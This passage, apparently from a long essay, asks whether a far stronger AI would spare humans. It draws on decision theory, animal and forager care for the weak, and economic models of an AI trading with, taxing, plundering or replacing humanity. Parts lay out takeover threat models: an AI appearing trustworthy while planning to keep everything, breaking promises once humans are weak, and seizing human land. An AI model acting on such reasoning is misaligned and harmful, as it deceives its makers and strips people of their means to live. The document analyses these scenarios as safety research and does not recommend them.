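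For the same reason, an agent that follows these theories will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma with someone who cooperates only with cooperators, but it will defect against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, because the painted word stays the same whatever the agent does.

The sceptics say that humans facing a superhuman AI would be much like the rock. The AI would have a reason to give them half the universe in return for being built only if they would have refused to release an AI that was going to keep everything. If they can't tell an AI that will share from one that won't, they will release both, and the one that keeps everything will end up with twice as much. An AI would also have a strong incentive to look trustworthy without being so. And people who could read an AI's long-term intentions well enough to enforce the bargain could probably build a kind one instead.

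The argument has an exception, and the chain of civilisations depends on it. Suppose an agent will play one donation game, with *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, against an opponent it can't identify in advance. One opponent in ten is a rock, and the other nine are enforcers, which help only agents that would help a rock. An agent that helps everyone gets 2 on average. One that exploits rocks gets 3 from the rock and nothing from the enforcers, an average of 0.3. If nine in ten opponents were rocks, exploiting them would be better, with an average of 2.7. Helping rocks is the better policy when enforcers make up more than a third of opponents, and that threshold is again *c*/*b*.

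The disagreement is therefore partly about how many powerful agents would punish the mistreatment of the powerless, and how much those agents have to offer. The sceptics expect very few. An alien power deciding whether to trade with an AI has no obvious reason to care that the AI once exploited beings who couldn't bargain, unless it is compassionate. Even if some compassionate powers exist, they would have to offer the AI more than the half a universe it gained by the exploitation.

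One reply is to ask the AI for less, perhaps a single star. The sceptics answer that an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would also want the paperclips it could make from that star, and would give the star up only if the chance of a reward in return were high enough. If the reward is at most everything within reach, 10²² stars, that chance must be above one in 10²². Pushing it below that level takes about as much evidence as 73 coin tosses all landing heads. The sceptics think a superintelligence could gather that much by studying its makers and seeing that they never had any idea how to check what it would do. This seems plausible for a bargain with its makers, since the evidence would be on Earth, but less plausible for ruling out an unknown observer outside the universe.

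Matolcsi and Rolf Nelson have each developed another reply, which relies on humans losing control to an AI in some possible futures but keeping it in others. Where humans keep control, they could find out what the AI would have done if it had won, and reward it for sparing them. Suppose humans win in one future out of ten and then use 1% of the universe to make the paperclips the AI wants. That is worth 0.1% of a universe to the AI on average, so it would gain by leaving humans up to about 0.11% of the universe in each of the nine futures where it wins. It would refuse if they asked for half the universe in return for 1%.

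*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* objects that such trades don't increase the total number of happy people across all futures, since the winners must give up resources so that the losers survive. A trade benefits people only if they would rather have something in every future than slightly more in the few that go well. Many people probably would. But the bargain protects humans because of what they own in the futures they win, so if they lost in every future, they would have nothing to offer in exchange for their survival.

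The simulators could instead threaten to make copies of the AI suffer if it was unkind. The sceptics think this would fail, because an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them. The old ladies in the example face no such threat, since at worst they miss a reward.

These arguments are all meant to persuade an agent that thinks about its choices, but selection may work against such an agent even if its reasoning is sound. Suppose two AIs compete for the same galaxy, and one sets aside a tenth of its resources for the weak because it hopes to pass a test. Any reward will arrive outside their world. Meanwhile, the other AI can put more resources into growth, which gives it an advantage if growth decides which of them takes the galaxy. The handicap would be tiny if the first AI set aside only a billionth, but selection would still not favour kindness unless something in their own world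 rewarded it.

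## Care for the injured, disabled and orphaned in animals and foraging peoples

Nobody has field data on civilisations that spare one another, but there is evidence on the simpler mechanisms. Biologists and anthropologists have watched many animals and people help companions who were wounded, orphaned, sick or disabled. A case tests whether selection favours helping those too weak to reciprocate only if the recipient is unrelated to the helper and can never repay, and the helper gives something up. The helping should also happen too often to be an accident.

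### Ants that rescue the wounded

Matabele ants live in sub-Saharan Africa and hunt only termites. Several hundred of them march to a termite feeding site, where termite soldiers bite off their legs or clamp onto them. For *Saving the injured* (2017), Frank, Schmitt and colleagues watched 53 raids in Ivory Coast, after which ants carried 154 nestmates home. When the researchers made 60 injured ants walk home alone, 19 died, most of them killed by spiders. Only 2 of 20 healthy ants died on the same walk.

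The researchers marked 40 of the rescued ants and saw 38 on later raids, sometimes less than an hour after the injury. An ant that has lost two legs is permanently injured, but after a day in the nest it runs about as fast as a healthy one. About a fifth of the ants in a raiding column have an old injury of this kind.

The best explanation for the rescues is that nestmates share an interest in their colony's success. Workers leave breeding to the queen and pass on their genes by helping to raise her young, so a worker benefits when an injured nestmate recovers and brings home more termites. In a model by Frank and colleagues, rescue allows a colony to be 28.7% larger. The ants attacked injured ants from other colonies, with whom they shared no such interest. "This is not an altruistic behavior," Erik Frank said in Cyprus Mail's *Ants march into battle and rescue their wounded comrades*.

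Ants also leave the worst injured behind. In *Wound treatment and selective help in a termite-hunting ant*, Frank, Wehrhahn and Linsenmair compared what happened to injured ants in the path of columns returning from a raid. Nestmates carried home 9 of 20 ants that had lost two legs, but only 1 of 20 that had lost five. An ant with one leg can do little work, so the colony would gain almost nothing by saving it.

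The helpers don't seem to make this judgement themselves, so selection can produce triage without it. An ant missing two legs folds into a compact shape that is easy to lift when a nestmate touches it. An ant missing five legs thrashes about, apparently trying to stand, and the nestmate eventually moves on. When the researchers coated some of these ants with the pheromone that calls for help, more nestmates tried to pick them up, but few succeeded.

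Inside the nest, ants hold a lightly injured nestmate's stump still and lick the wound for up to four minutes at a time. When the researchers cut two legs off ants and kept them alone on ordinary soil, 80% died within a day, but only 10% died if they had first spent an hour with their nestmates. According to *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society*, workers can also tell when a wound is infected, and the secretions they apply reduce deaths among infected ants by 90%. But when the researchers put ants missing five legs at the nest entrance, nestmates carried them out again, and all the injured ants died.

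Florida carpenter ants have lost the gland that makes these secretions, and they amputate instead. In *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society* (2024), Frank, Buffat and colleagues infected wounds in the femur, the upper part of the leg, in 24 ants. Nestmates bit off the leg in 21 cases, and all 21 ants survived. The other three died. Nestmates never amputated for wounds lower on the leg, where bacteria reach the body faster and amputation works only if it is immediate. Instead, they spent longer cleaning those wounds.

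This care takes little from the helpers. In the first three hours after an upper-leg injury, nestmates spent an average of about 14 minutes licking and biting. The University of Würzburg's *Carpenter Ants* (2025) describes an African species that amputates whether or not the wound is infected, because by the time an infection shows, it is too late. Amputation more than doubles the injured ants' survival.

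### Vampire bats and missed meals

Vampire bats live only on blood, and some nights a bat fails to get any. *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships* (Ripperger and Carter, 2021) describes how females often regurgitate blood for a hungry companion they have a close bond with, whether or not she is a relative.

The review *Reciprocity* describes experiments in which researchers removed a captive bat from its colony, fasted it for a day, then returned it and recorded which bats fed it. In the wild and in captivity, bats that give more to a partner tend to receive more from it. A donor gives up part of a meal, and the hungry bat can return the favour once it has fed and the donor has not. Repeated exchange between partners explains this well, although close partners probably also benefit from keeping each other alive.

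The correlation alone can't prove that bats give because they expect to be repaid. *Game theory in biology* cites a review that concluded that firm evidence of reciprocity in animals is rare and that alternatives such as coercion and immediate mutual benefit are more important. But which explanation is right matters little for Ben. The bats in the fasting experiments had missed one day's food and could hunt again the next night. In Leimar and Bshary's simulation, an individual that kept asking and never gave would have received less and less.

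### Chimpanzees that adopt orphans

Adoption demands far more of the helper. Chimpanzees depend on their mothers for years, and orphans under five usually die. In *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees* (2010), Boesch, Bolé and colleagues reported on 27 years of observation in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. Of 36 young chimpanzees that outlived their mothers by at least two months, adults adopted 18, staying with them, waiting for them on journeys, defending them and sharing food with them.

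Half of the adoptions were by males, although male chimpanzees normally do little for their own young. One male, Porthos, carried a small female, Gia, on his back for 17 months, even into clashes with neighbouring groups. Genetic tests showed that they weren't related. Another male, Fredy, adopted an unrelated infant and shared his nest with it every night. One morning he cracked 196 nuts in about two hours and gave the infant pieces of 79% of them. Helping could also make a male vulnerable. Ulysse, a middle-ranking male, abandoned two orphans after his rivals began to harass them.

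In *'Adoption' by Maternal Siblings in Wild Chimpanzees*, Hobaiter, Schel and colleagues (2014) added records from three sites in East Africa. They found 36 cases of care across the four sites, including two in which the mother later returned.

| Who took care of the infant | Cases | Delay before care began | Alive a year after losing the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older sibling under 12 | 10 | Up to a week | 70% |
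| Older sibling aged 12 or over | 4 | A week to a month | 100% |
| Other relative | 2 | Up to a week | 0% |
| No known relation | 20 | A week to 18 months | 80% |

Non-relatives accounted for more than half the cases, but they were a last resort. Non-relatives adopted none of the 16 orphans that had an older maternal sibling in the group, even when that sibling was too young to breed. They also took an average of five months to adopt an orphan, compared with less than two weeks for siblings.

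That delay makes their success rate look better than it was. An orphan adopted after five months had already survived the most dangerous months on its own, while one that died in the second week never entered the table. Survival also depended on age. Only 42% of orphans under four lived for another year, compared with 95% of those aged four or more, and once Hobaiter and colleagues allowed for age, it made no clear difference who the adopter was.

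It is hard to show that adoption saves lives. At Taï, adopted orphans were no more likely than other orphans to survive for two years, perhaps because disease and leopards killed so many chimpanzees, adopted or not. In the Sonso community in Uganda, all seven orphans that received care survived, but three of the four that received none did not. Two of those three disappeared with their mothers, so whatever killed their mothers may have killed them too. Excluding them leaves only one death among the orphans without care.

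An orphan could eventually repay its adopter. Boesch and colleagues suggest that a young male might become his ageing adopter's ally about ten years later. Hobaiter and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because females usually leave the community when they grow up, and 11 of the 20 infants that non-relatives looked after were female. Researchers also have not found that adopters gain a reputation that helps them breed, or that chimpanzees punish each other for ignoring an orphan.

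Bonds formed for other reasons explain the pattern better. Siblings have spent every day together, whereas an orphan with no siblings must first make friends. Taï chimpanzees mix more than those at other sites, and 13 of the 18 adoptions there involved non-relatives. Boesch and colleagues think this is because of leopards. Where predators often wound chimpanzees, those that tend the injured and defend one another may do better, and they may then come to care for orphans too. Adoption would then be a by-product, like the care for a stranger's infant in the earlier example.

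Animals have also adopted young from outside their family or social group. *Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group* (Tokuyama, Toda and colleagues, 2021) reports the first adoptions of this kind in great apes. One of the two females already had two dependent young. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* describes an adoption in a captive colony that researchers had assembled from unrelated groups. In *Fostering of a wild, injured, juvenile by a neighbouring group*, Barbary macaques took in a badly hurt juvenile they didn't know. The paper notes that adopting can delay a female's next birth and leave less for her own young, and concludes that adoption is most likely a by-product of the urge to help with infants.

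As far as anyone could tell, none of these recipients was weak for life, since a healthy orphan grows up. The cases are therefore good evidence that care can extend to non-relatives, but they provide little evidence about what happens to companions who will never be of use.

### Disabled monkeys and apes: tolerance or care?

Many primates live for years with missing hands, deformed limbs or old injuries. According to Scientific Frontline (2024), a Montreal team led by Brogan Stewart and Sarah Turner reviewed 114 studies and found that disabled primates often invented new ways of doing things. They also benefited from flexible behaviour by their mothers early in life and by other group members later. A high proportion of the studies linked the disability to human activity.

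Survival alone doesn't show whether a disabled monkey received care from its group. Bringing food to a monkey that has no hands is care, but letting it feed beside others is only tolerance, and may require them to give up nothing except a little space. People also feed many of the best-studied groups of macaques, so a monkey that couldn't find enough to eat in a forest may manage quite well without help from its companions.

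Japanese macaques' treatment of disabled group members looks more like tolerance than care. *Social grooming efficiency and techniques are influenced by manual impairment* reports that disabled females rested more than other females and had fewer grooming partners, though they groomed more with relatives. The paper suggests that this reflects how disabled monkeys choose to use their time more than any bias against them. Monkeys with damaged hands are worse at cleaning fur, but they make about as many grooming movements in two minutes as other monkeys do, so being groomed by them probably feels much the same. This gives them a way to repay others that Ben lacks.

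There is clearer evidence of active care between mothers and infants. *The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez et al., 2024) mentions a wild chimpanzee with Down syndrome that lived for 23 months. Its mother looked after it with the help of her eldest daughter. When the daughter had her own infant and stopped helping, the mother couldn't provide enough care and the disabled infant died. It could never have repaid either of them, but both were close relatives. Selection would also favor the daughter's switch from helping her sibling to caring for her own infant.

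### Breaking up fights and hunts

Powerful animals sometimes protect weaker ones by stopping a fight without taking sides, which biologists call policing. *Impartial third-party interventions in captive chimpanzees* (2012), by Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues, describes this behavior. Policing was rare across the groups but became more frequent when relationships were unstable. In the group where it was most common, only the two top-ranking males did it.

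A male who stops a fight can benefit even if the loser never repays him. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (2006), Jessica Flack and colleagues temporarily removed a few males that did much of the policing in a large captive group of pigtailed macaques. The remaining monkeys fought more, and each played and groomed with fewer partners. A policing male lives in the group too, so he has a stake in keeping the peace. He also risks little, since few monkeys will attack him. Similarly, bystanders in Gavrilets's simulations evolved to help when they were likely to win.

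Siding with losers can also have a political use. The primatologist Frans de Waal described Luit, a male chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who mostly supported winners while he was rising through the ranks. After he reached the top, he mostly supported losers, which may have kept any rival from becoming too strong. A weak chimpanzee gains from this only as long as its enemy is also a threat to the top male.

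Humpback whales have protected animals that could never repay them. In *Humpback whales interfering when mammal-eating killer whales attack other species* (2017), Robert Pitman and colleagues collected accounts of 115 encounters between humpbacks and killer whales. Humpbacks often approached and harassed killer whales during an attack, and the prey sometimes escaped. Only 11% of the prey were humpbacks, and the rest belonged to ten other species, including seals, sea lions and a fish.

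A seal can't repay a humpback, isn't related to it and can't improve its reputation. But Pitman and colleagues think that the whales may respond to the sounds of a killer-whale attack before they know what the victim is. Killer whales do attack humpback calves, so a whale that always comes may save its own calf or a relative's often enough to make up for the wasted trips. Helping a seal would then be a by-product of a response that benefits humpbacks. It is harder to explain why the whales keep interfering once they can see the seal, and Pitman and colleagues don't rule out altruism between species, even if it is unintentional. In either case, the whales protect the seal for a few minutes and don't have to feed it afterwards.

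### Sick foragers and needy herders

Human foragers feed people who can't feed themselves. For *Illness, injury, and disability among Shiwiar forager-horticulturalists* (2004), Lawrence Sugiyama examined and interviewed 40 Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Between them they had suffered 678 illnesses and injuries. Sugiyama argues that many people would have died if others hadn't provided for them while they were sick or injured.

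This looks like the mutual insurance of Sugden's workmates. The help may last for weeks and take a good deal of food from hunters, but most recipients recover. Families also provide much of the help. The Shiwiar evidence therefore supports repayment and kinship as explanations, but is less informative about help for anyone who won't recover and has no family nearby.

*“It's a Wonderful Life”* (Michael Gurven, Wesley Allen-Arave, Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado, 2000) describes food sharing among the Aché, forager-horticulturalists in Paraguay. Some Aché regularly gave away more food than they received, which makes little sense if sharing only evens out good and bad days. When they were ill or injured, people who had produced and shared more than average got more food, and from more people, than those who had produced and shared less.

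This help may reward past generosity, or neighbours may want the best providers to recover. The two explanations are hard to separate because the people who produced a lot also shared a lot. Tooby and Cosmides would expect the second, since a good hunter is hard to replace. Under either explanation, someone who has never been able to hunt or share would get the least help. If Ben had fallen ill late in life, he would do better under the first, because he would have a record of sharing.

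The Maasai of East Africa, who herd cattle, have a kind of partnership called *osotua* (literally "umbilical cord"), in which neither partner keeps a tally of debts. According to the anthropologist Lee Cronk, a partner may ask for help only when he is in need and only for as much as he needs, and the other must give it if he can do so without falling into need himself. In *Risk-pooling and herd survival* (2011), Athena Aktipis, Cronk and Rolando de Aguiar simulated pairs of families whose herds suffered random disasters, and the herds lasted longer when the families followed this rule.

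An unlucky family could receive cattle for years under such a rule and never give a cow back. The rule is more generous than tit-for-tat and resembles Vanderschraaf's idea of asking people to contribute only if they can. But people enter an osotua relationship with a particular person, and each partner gains on average because disaster can strike either of them. A herder would have no selfish reason to become the partner of a man he knew would always be in need, although he might do so out of friendship.

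### What bones can show

Evidence for long-term care before written records comes mainly from skeletons of people who lived for years with serious disabilities. *Caring for people with disability and human growth* mentions Romito 2, a young person with a severe growth disorder who lived in southern Italy towards the end of the last ice age. It also cites the archaeologist Lorna Tilley, who lists 38 similar cases dating from 1.77 million years ago to the 17th century. Tilley considers these a very small part of the thousands of reports of people who survived for some time with a probable disability.

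A striking recent case is a piece of bone from around a child's inner ear, found among animal bones from an old excavation at Cova Negra, a cave in eastern Spain. The bone came from a disturbed, undated layer, so researchers first had to work out the child's species. From the shape of the ear canals, Conde-Valverde and colleagues calculated a 94% probability that the child was a Neanderthal. They estimate that the child was at least six years old.

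Several parts of the ear were malformed. One canal was too wide, a duct beside it was several times its normal width, and the cochlea was small. In people alive today, such malformations cause severe hearing loss, poor balance and attacks of vertigo. Conde-Valverde and colleagues compared six syndromes that can affect these structures and found that only Down syndrome fitted all the malformations.

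The researchers base their argument for care on more than the bone. Babies with Down syndrome often suck weakly and learn to walk late. Neanderthals moved around a lot, so it is hard to see how a mother could have carried and fed such a child for years while doing her other work. Others in the group therefore probably helped her with the child or with that work. Since the child couldn't have repaid them, the researchers think this help was part of a wider habit of raising children together.

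Six years looks exceptional compared with the ages other prehistoric children with Down syndrome reached. *Cases of trisomy 21 and trisomy 18 among historic and prehistoric individuals* searched ancient DNA from 9,855 people and found six with Down syndrome, besides confirming one known case. None had lived longer than 16 months. But the effects of Down syndrome vary, and the child from Cova Negra may have had a milder form than they did. A single ear bone can't show whether the child had a healthy heart or how well the child could walk.

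If the researchers are right on every point, the child would have received years of help that it could never return, which is more than any of the animal cases offers. But its mother was a close relative, and other helpers may have been too. Unrelated helpers could also have been helping the mother, who was able to gather food and look after their children in return. So the child's inability to return the help doesn't show that the helpers got nothing back from anyone.

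Sceptics question an earlier step in such arguments, the inference that an individual who survived with an impairment must have received care. The anthropologist David DeGusta examined such a claim about a Neanderthal jaw from France whose owner had lost many teeth. In Science News' *Care-Worn Fossils*, he points out that wild monkeys and apes survive with as much tooth loss and bone disease, and nobody concludes that their companions keep them alive. The anthropologist John Hawks also notes that many primates live with missing limbs without direct care. This again raises the problem of telling tolerance from care, and with fossils, researchers cannot observe whether others fed the individual.

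Hawks describes a young person from Liang Tebo in Indonesia who survived for years after a leg amputation more than 31,000 years ago. If somebody removed the leg deliberately, as the discoverers believe, then at least one other person treated the patient. That would be stronger evidence of care than an old fracture that healed badly.

Motives are even harder to recover. Dettwyler, in *Can paleopathology provide evidence for “compassion”?*, argues that signs of impairment in a skeleton don't justify conclusions about the community's attitudes or a disabled person's quality of life. She also criticises archaeologists for treating physical traits as the only measure of what a person could produce. Somebody who couldn't hunt might have minded children, made tools or known where to find water in a drought. If so, some of the people in these graves could have reciprocated the help they received.

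Supporters of the care hypothesis, including Tilley, answer that researchers can infer from a particular disability what help a person would have needed. This is reasonable if the person couldn't move or eat unaided, since they would soon have died if their companions had merely left them alone. The inference is weaker for a withered arm, because a person with one might have survived without help.

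### The cases nobody writes down

Published cases can overstate how often animals help, because a chimpanzee that carries a stranger's infant for 17 months is more likely to be described in a scientific paper than one that walks past an orphan. If animals help 5% of the time, and observers write up half of the rescues they see but only one in 50 of the occasions when an animal does nothing, 57% of the written cases will be about help.

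People on a boat are much more likely to report a humpback charging at killer whales than one swimming on, so the 115 accounts can't show how often humpbacks respond to an attack. Reviews of disabled primates have a related weakness, because researchers can study only the animals that survived long enough for someone to notice them. Ancient skeletons share this weakness, because the remains of a child whose group abandoned it at birth look much like those of any other infant, if the bones last at all.

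Help looks less common when researchers count every injured or orphaned animal, including those that weren't helped. In the experiments on Matabele ants, 19 of 20 badly injured ants didn't get home. The Sonso researchers counted 11 orphans over 21 years, and an unrelated adult adopted one of them, after it had spent 11 months alone. Such counts are scarce even for ants. *Feeding ecology and behavioral adaptations shape injury patterns in central European ants*, from 2026, notes that researchers still poorly understand how often injuries happen in nature. Without that number, nobody can say what share of the injured receive help.

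The evidence can also understate how much care occurs. An observer is unlikely to record a sister sharing her food with a disabled brother every evening, and a researcher who visits for a season won't see care that lasts for decades. Skeletal remains show no trace of some kinds of care, such as keeping a blind person company. But much of this unrecorded help probably occurs within families.

None of the animal cases here is a clear example of regular, lasting care for an unrelated companion that could never become useful. The seals that humpbacks protect come closest to being permanently unable to repay, but the whales help them only briefly. Orphans get lasting care from non-relatives, but they usually grow up to be able adults. Humans certainly do provide such care, as the parish laws of Hume's Britain show, but the evidence from foragers mostly concerns relatives, people who will recover,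 and people who gave generously before they fell ill.

Foragers don't always help their weaker members. In *Ache Life History* (1996), Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado report that the Aché, when they still lived in the forest, sometimes killed children who had lost a parent and left behind old people who could no longer keep up. The children and grandchildren of these foragers later brought food to sick neighbours on the reservations. In the forest, the Aché moved camp constantly and would have had to carry an orphan or a frail old man, which took far more effort than bringing a meal to someone in the next house.

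## What a far stronger AI would gain or lose by sparing humans

The Aché stopped caring for people when it took too much effort, and an AI far stronger than humanity might similarly weigh what it gains by sparing humans against what it loses. Suppose it has its own goals, such as making paperclips, and gives human welfare no weight. If it spares humans, it gives up land, energy and sunlight that it could use itself. That loss is *c* in the two-party condition. Humans can offset it only if they produce something that serves the AI's goals, can harm the AI, or can deal with someone else instead.

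### Trading with ants

People who doubt that a far stronger AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, replies that ants could do plenty of useful work. She estimates that a colony of a million could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria every day for about $5 worth of food, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. Ants could also clean inside pipes, where people can't reach.

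In her view, humans don't hire ants because they can't tell them what to do or what they would get in return. An ant may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If people could explain that the ants would get a plate of honey for leaving the house and poison for staying, both sides would gain. An AI could explain such things to humans, so this obstacle to trade would disappear.

But the ants' wages also depend on the price of alternatives. If a shop sold crumb-sized robots that did the same work for $1 a day, nobody would pay ants $5. And people would offer honey only if it was less trouble than poison. Grace accepts that AIs may eventually do everything humans can, and that humans could then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She adds that AIs may become powerful before they reach that point, so humans might keep some niche uses for a while.

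### Trade compared with plunder

Trade can benefit both sides even when one is worse at making everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates this with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

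The theorem compares trade only with no trade, so it leaves out what Freedonia could gain by invading. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work, so it would do better to seize Sylvania's land if that were easy and the land were worth more than an hour's work. Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless people stop its development, makes this point about European settlers and Native Americans. The settlers could gain from trade, but the land was sometimes worth more to them than anything its owners could sell.

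Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose a horse can still do $5 worth of hauling a day after lorries arrive, but eats $8 worth of hay. The horse still has work to do, but its owner loses $3 a day by keeping it. Humans would be in the same position if an AI could make more from their land and sunlight than they could offer in exchange. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could.

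Today, conquest often destroys most of what the conqueror wants. *AGI and War*, a forum essay, observes that the United States could occupy Mexico but would lose a trading partner, because much of Mexico's wealth comes from the work Mexicans do. Once AI makes human labour cheap, people will live mainly off their property, which is much easier to steal than labour.

Before then, humans and AIs may need each other for a time. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law both sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best to disempower or destroy the other permanently, even though the conflict would be very destructive. They propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and go to court, so that both sides could expect more from years of trade than from one attack.

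Even then, the two sides might fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives two reasons. Humans can't easily measure what an AI is capable of, so the sides may disagree about who would win. And neither side may be able to commit to a deal. An AI that is getting stronger has trouble credibly promising that it won't demand more later, which gives humans a reason to fight while they can.

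### Thompson's four cases

Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips and does not care about the humans who own the zinc. He worsens the humans' position in four steps and asks at each step whether the AI would take everything.

At first, a government can punish the AI, perhaps by fining it or cutting off its electricity. The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but it will buy if it expects to be punished for stealing. The threat works only if the humans would lose less by carrying it out than by tolerating the theft. The same was true of Ben's threat to break Ann's tools.

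In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, humans can move some of their production to the territory of a rival that takes less. It may therefore do better to take only part of what they produce, so that they stay.

In the third case, humans have nowhere to go. Thompson's AI would still take only part of what they make, because people who lose everything they make will stop making much. The economist Mancur Olson used this argument to explain why a secure dictator taxes his subjects instead of taking all they have.

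The same condition applies to skimming and taxing. Let *S* be what the AI gets by plundering now, *s* what it gets in each later round after a plunder (not a stake, here), and *T* what it gets in every round by taxing. Taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and plundering is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI does at least as well by taxing when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose plundering yields *S* = 10 in the first period and *s* = 1 in each later period, while taxing yields *T* = 6 in every period. Taxing is then worth at least as much as plundering if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.44. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and plundering 19.

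Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can keep backups and needn't die of old age. But its discount factor, δ, also depends on how secure its position is. If a rival has a 60% chance of taking its territory each round, δ can't be above 0.4, and the AI does better to plunder, however long it might live.

A taxed human gets nothing in return. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, where the AI would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output enough. The AI would also have a reason to raise children, because they will work later. But even if its self-interest protected humanity as a whole, it would have no reason to feed someone like Ben, who can never work.

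In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. Humans respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it must pay in advance and wait for humans to make it. Suppose zinc bought this way is worth 5 to the AI on delivery, and it could get 4 at once by ignoring humans and doing something else. It will pay in advance if it values a delivery in the next period at least 80% as much as the same delivery now. Thompson takes the idea from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

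Humans don't have to trust the AI in this arrangement, because it does its part first. That makes it much safer for them than the bargain described earlier, in which they release an AI in return for a promised share of the universe. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare that bargain to the treaties that Europeans broke once Native American tribes were too weak to resist.

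Paying in advance also makes sense only if the AI can't force people to work. Thompson assumes that it could in discussing slavery. An AI with only one chance to steal might not have time to set up a system of forced labour, but one strong enough to hold humans captive would have less need to buy their cooperation.

### If the AI can replace human output

Thompson assumes that the AI earns little after plundering. But the AI could put its own machines on the land and use the energy humans had been using. If it then earned *G* per round, the condition for taxing would become δ(*S* − *G*) ≥ *S* − *T*, with *G* in place of *s*. With *S* = 10 and *T* = 6, the AI needs to be more patient as *G* rises.

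| What the AI earns per round after replacing humans (*G*) | Lowest δ at which it prefers to tax them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 6 or more | none |

Once *G* is above *T*, a more patient AI gains more by replacing humans. If *G* is 8, it gains 22 at δ = 0.9 and 202 at δ = 0.99. If humans could put up a fight that lowered the AI's payoff by 100, that would deter the less patient AI but not the more patient one.

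Rival AIs wouldn't help humans either. In the second case, they compete for humans because of what humans produce. If each human used more land and energy than their work was worth, a rival would have no reason to let them in.

Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if the AI could mine zinc better than humans, it might prefer to spend its computing power on designing spacecraft and leave the mining to them. This is reasonable while computing power is scarce. But the AI could build simple mining machines that need very little computing power. It would then keep human miners only if they made better use of the same land and energy than the machines.

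In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares uses cows and horses to illustrate what a far stronger AI might gain from sparing humans. People keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and many of those left are alive because people like them. Soares expects that a capable enough AI could rearrange a human's atoms into a better trading partner.

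Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that humans could pay it to pollute less, but it is hard to see what they could offer such an AI. If it wants their land or sunlight, it could take those without making a deal.

### Would AIs respect human property?

Humans who produce nothing might still keep their property if AIs need secure property among themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares future humans to a retiree choosing a country to live in. She has few skills to sell and doesn't need to share the locals' values, but she wants them to respect her savings. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on their investments if AIs settled disputes with humans under the same law they used with each other.

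Guive Assadi develops this argument in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, worth about $1 trillion in total. They could change the Constitution, and they would win a war. His main answer is that people elsewhere would wonder whether they were next, and would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to seize what humans own, even if humans no longer worked.

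The argument holds only if there are many AIs and none of them can manage alone. A single AI stronger than everyone else combined would not need to worry about alarming the others. Assadi gives a 5–10% chance of the kind of explosive software self-improvement that could produce such an AI.

The other AIs might also agree to exclude only humans, much as Eriksson's contributors could leave out the permanently inactive. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Daniel Filan suggests that AIs could keep property rights for everyone who does useful work and deny them to everyone else. Assadi replies that today's useful AI will be obsolete one day too, and will then be living off its savings just as humans are, so it should oppose any rule that lets others take property from those who do no useful work.

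Even an AI that never expected to become obsolete might have to consider whether seizing human property would frighten the weaker AIs it employs. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, humans receive 5 of that as owners, and weaker AIs do work worth 40. If the strongest AIs seized the 5 and the weaker AIs were frightened into asking for more than an eighth extra in pay, the strongest would lose more than they gained. If humans received 30, the strongest would lose only if the weaker AIs asked for more than 75% extra, so by this argument a small human holding is safer than a large one.

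The weaker AIs can't make this threat if they are easy to replace. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers, whereas a person who conquered Alaska wouldn't gain a copy of himself. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first, and that small AIs may always be better suited to simple, repetitive jobs.

Weaker AIs also have less to fear under a rule that lets AIs, but not humans, keep their property when they retire. Sugden's workmates might have trouble telling who would never work again, but an AI could usually tell whether an owner was human. A rule that protected everyone who had ever contributed would include humans, since they built the first AIs, but a rule that covered only AIs would protect the AIs just as well.

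Assadi doubts that AIs would draw the line between themselves and humans. If AIs spend decades working in companies alongside humans, alliances may cut across the two groups, and most ways of dividing the world don't lead to war. He thinks that denying AIs any rights would make such a division more likely by giving all AIs a common grievance. Some cases would also be hard to classify, such as a digital copy of a human brain. These considerations make excluding humans less convenient, but it could still be profitable.

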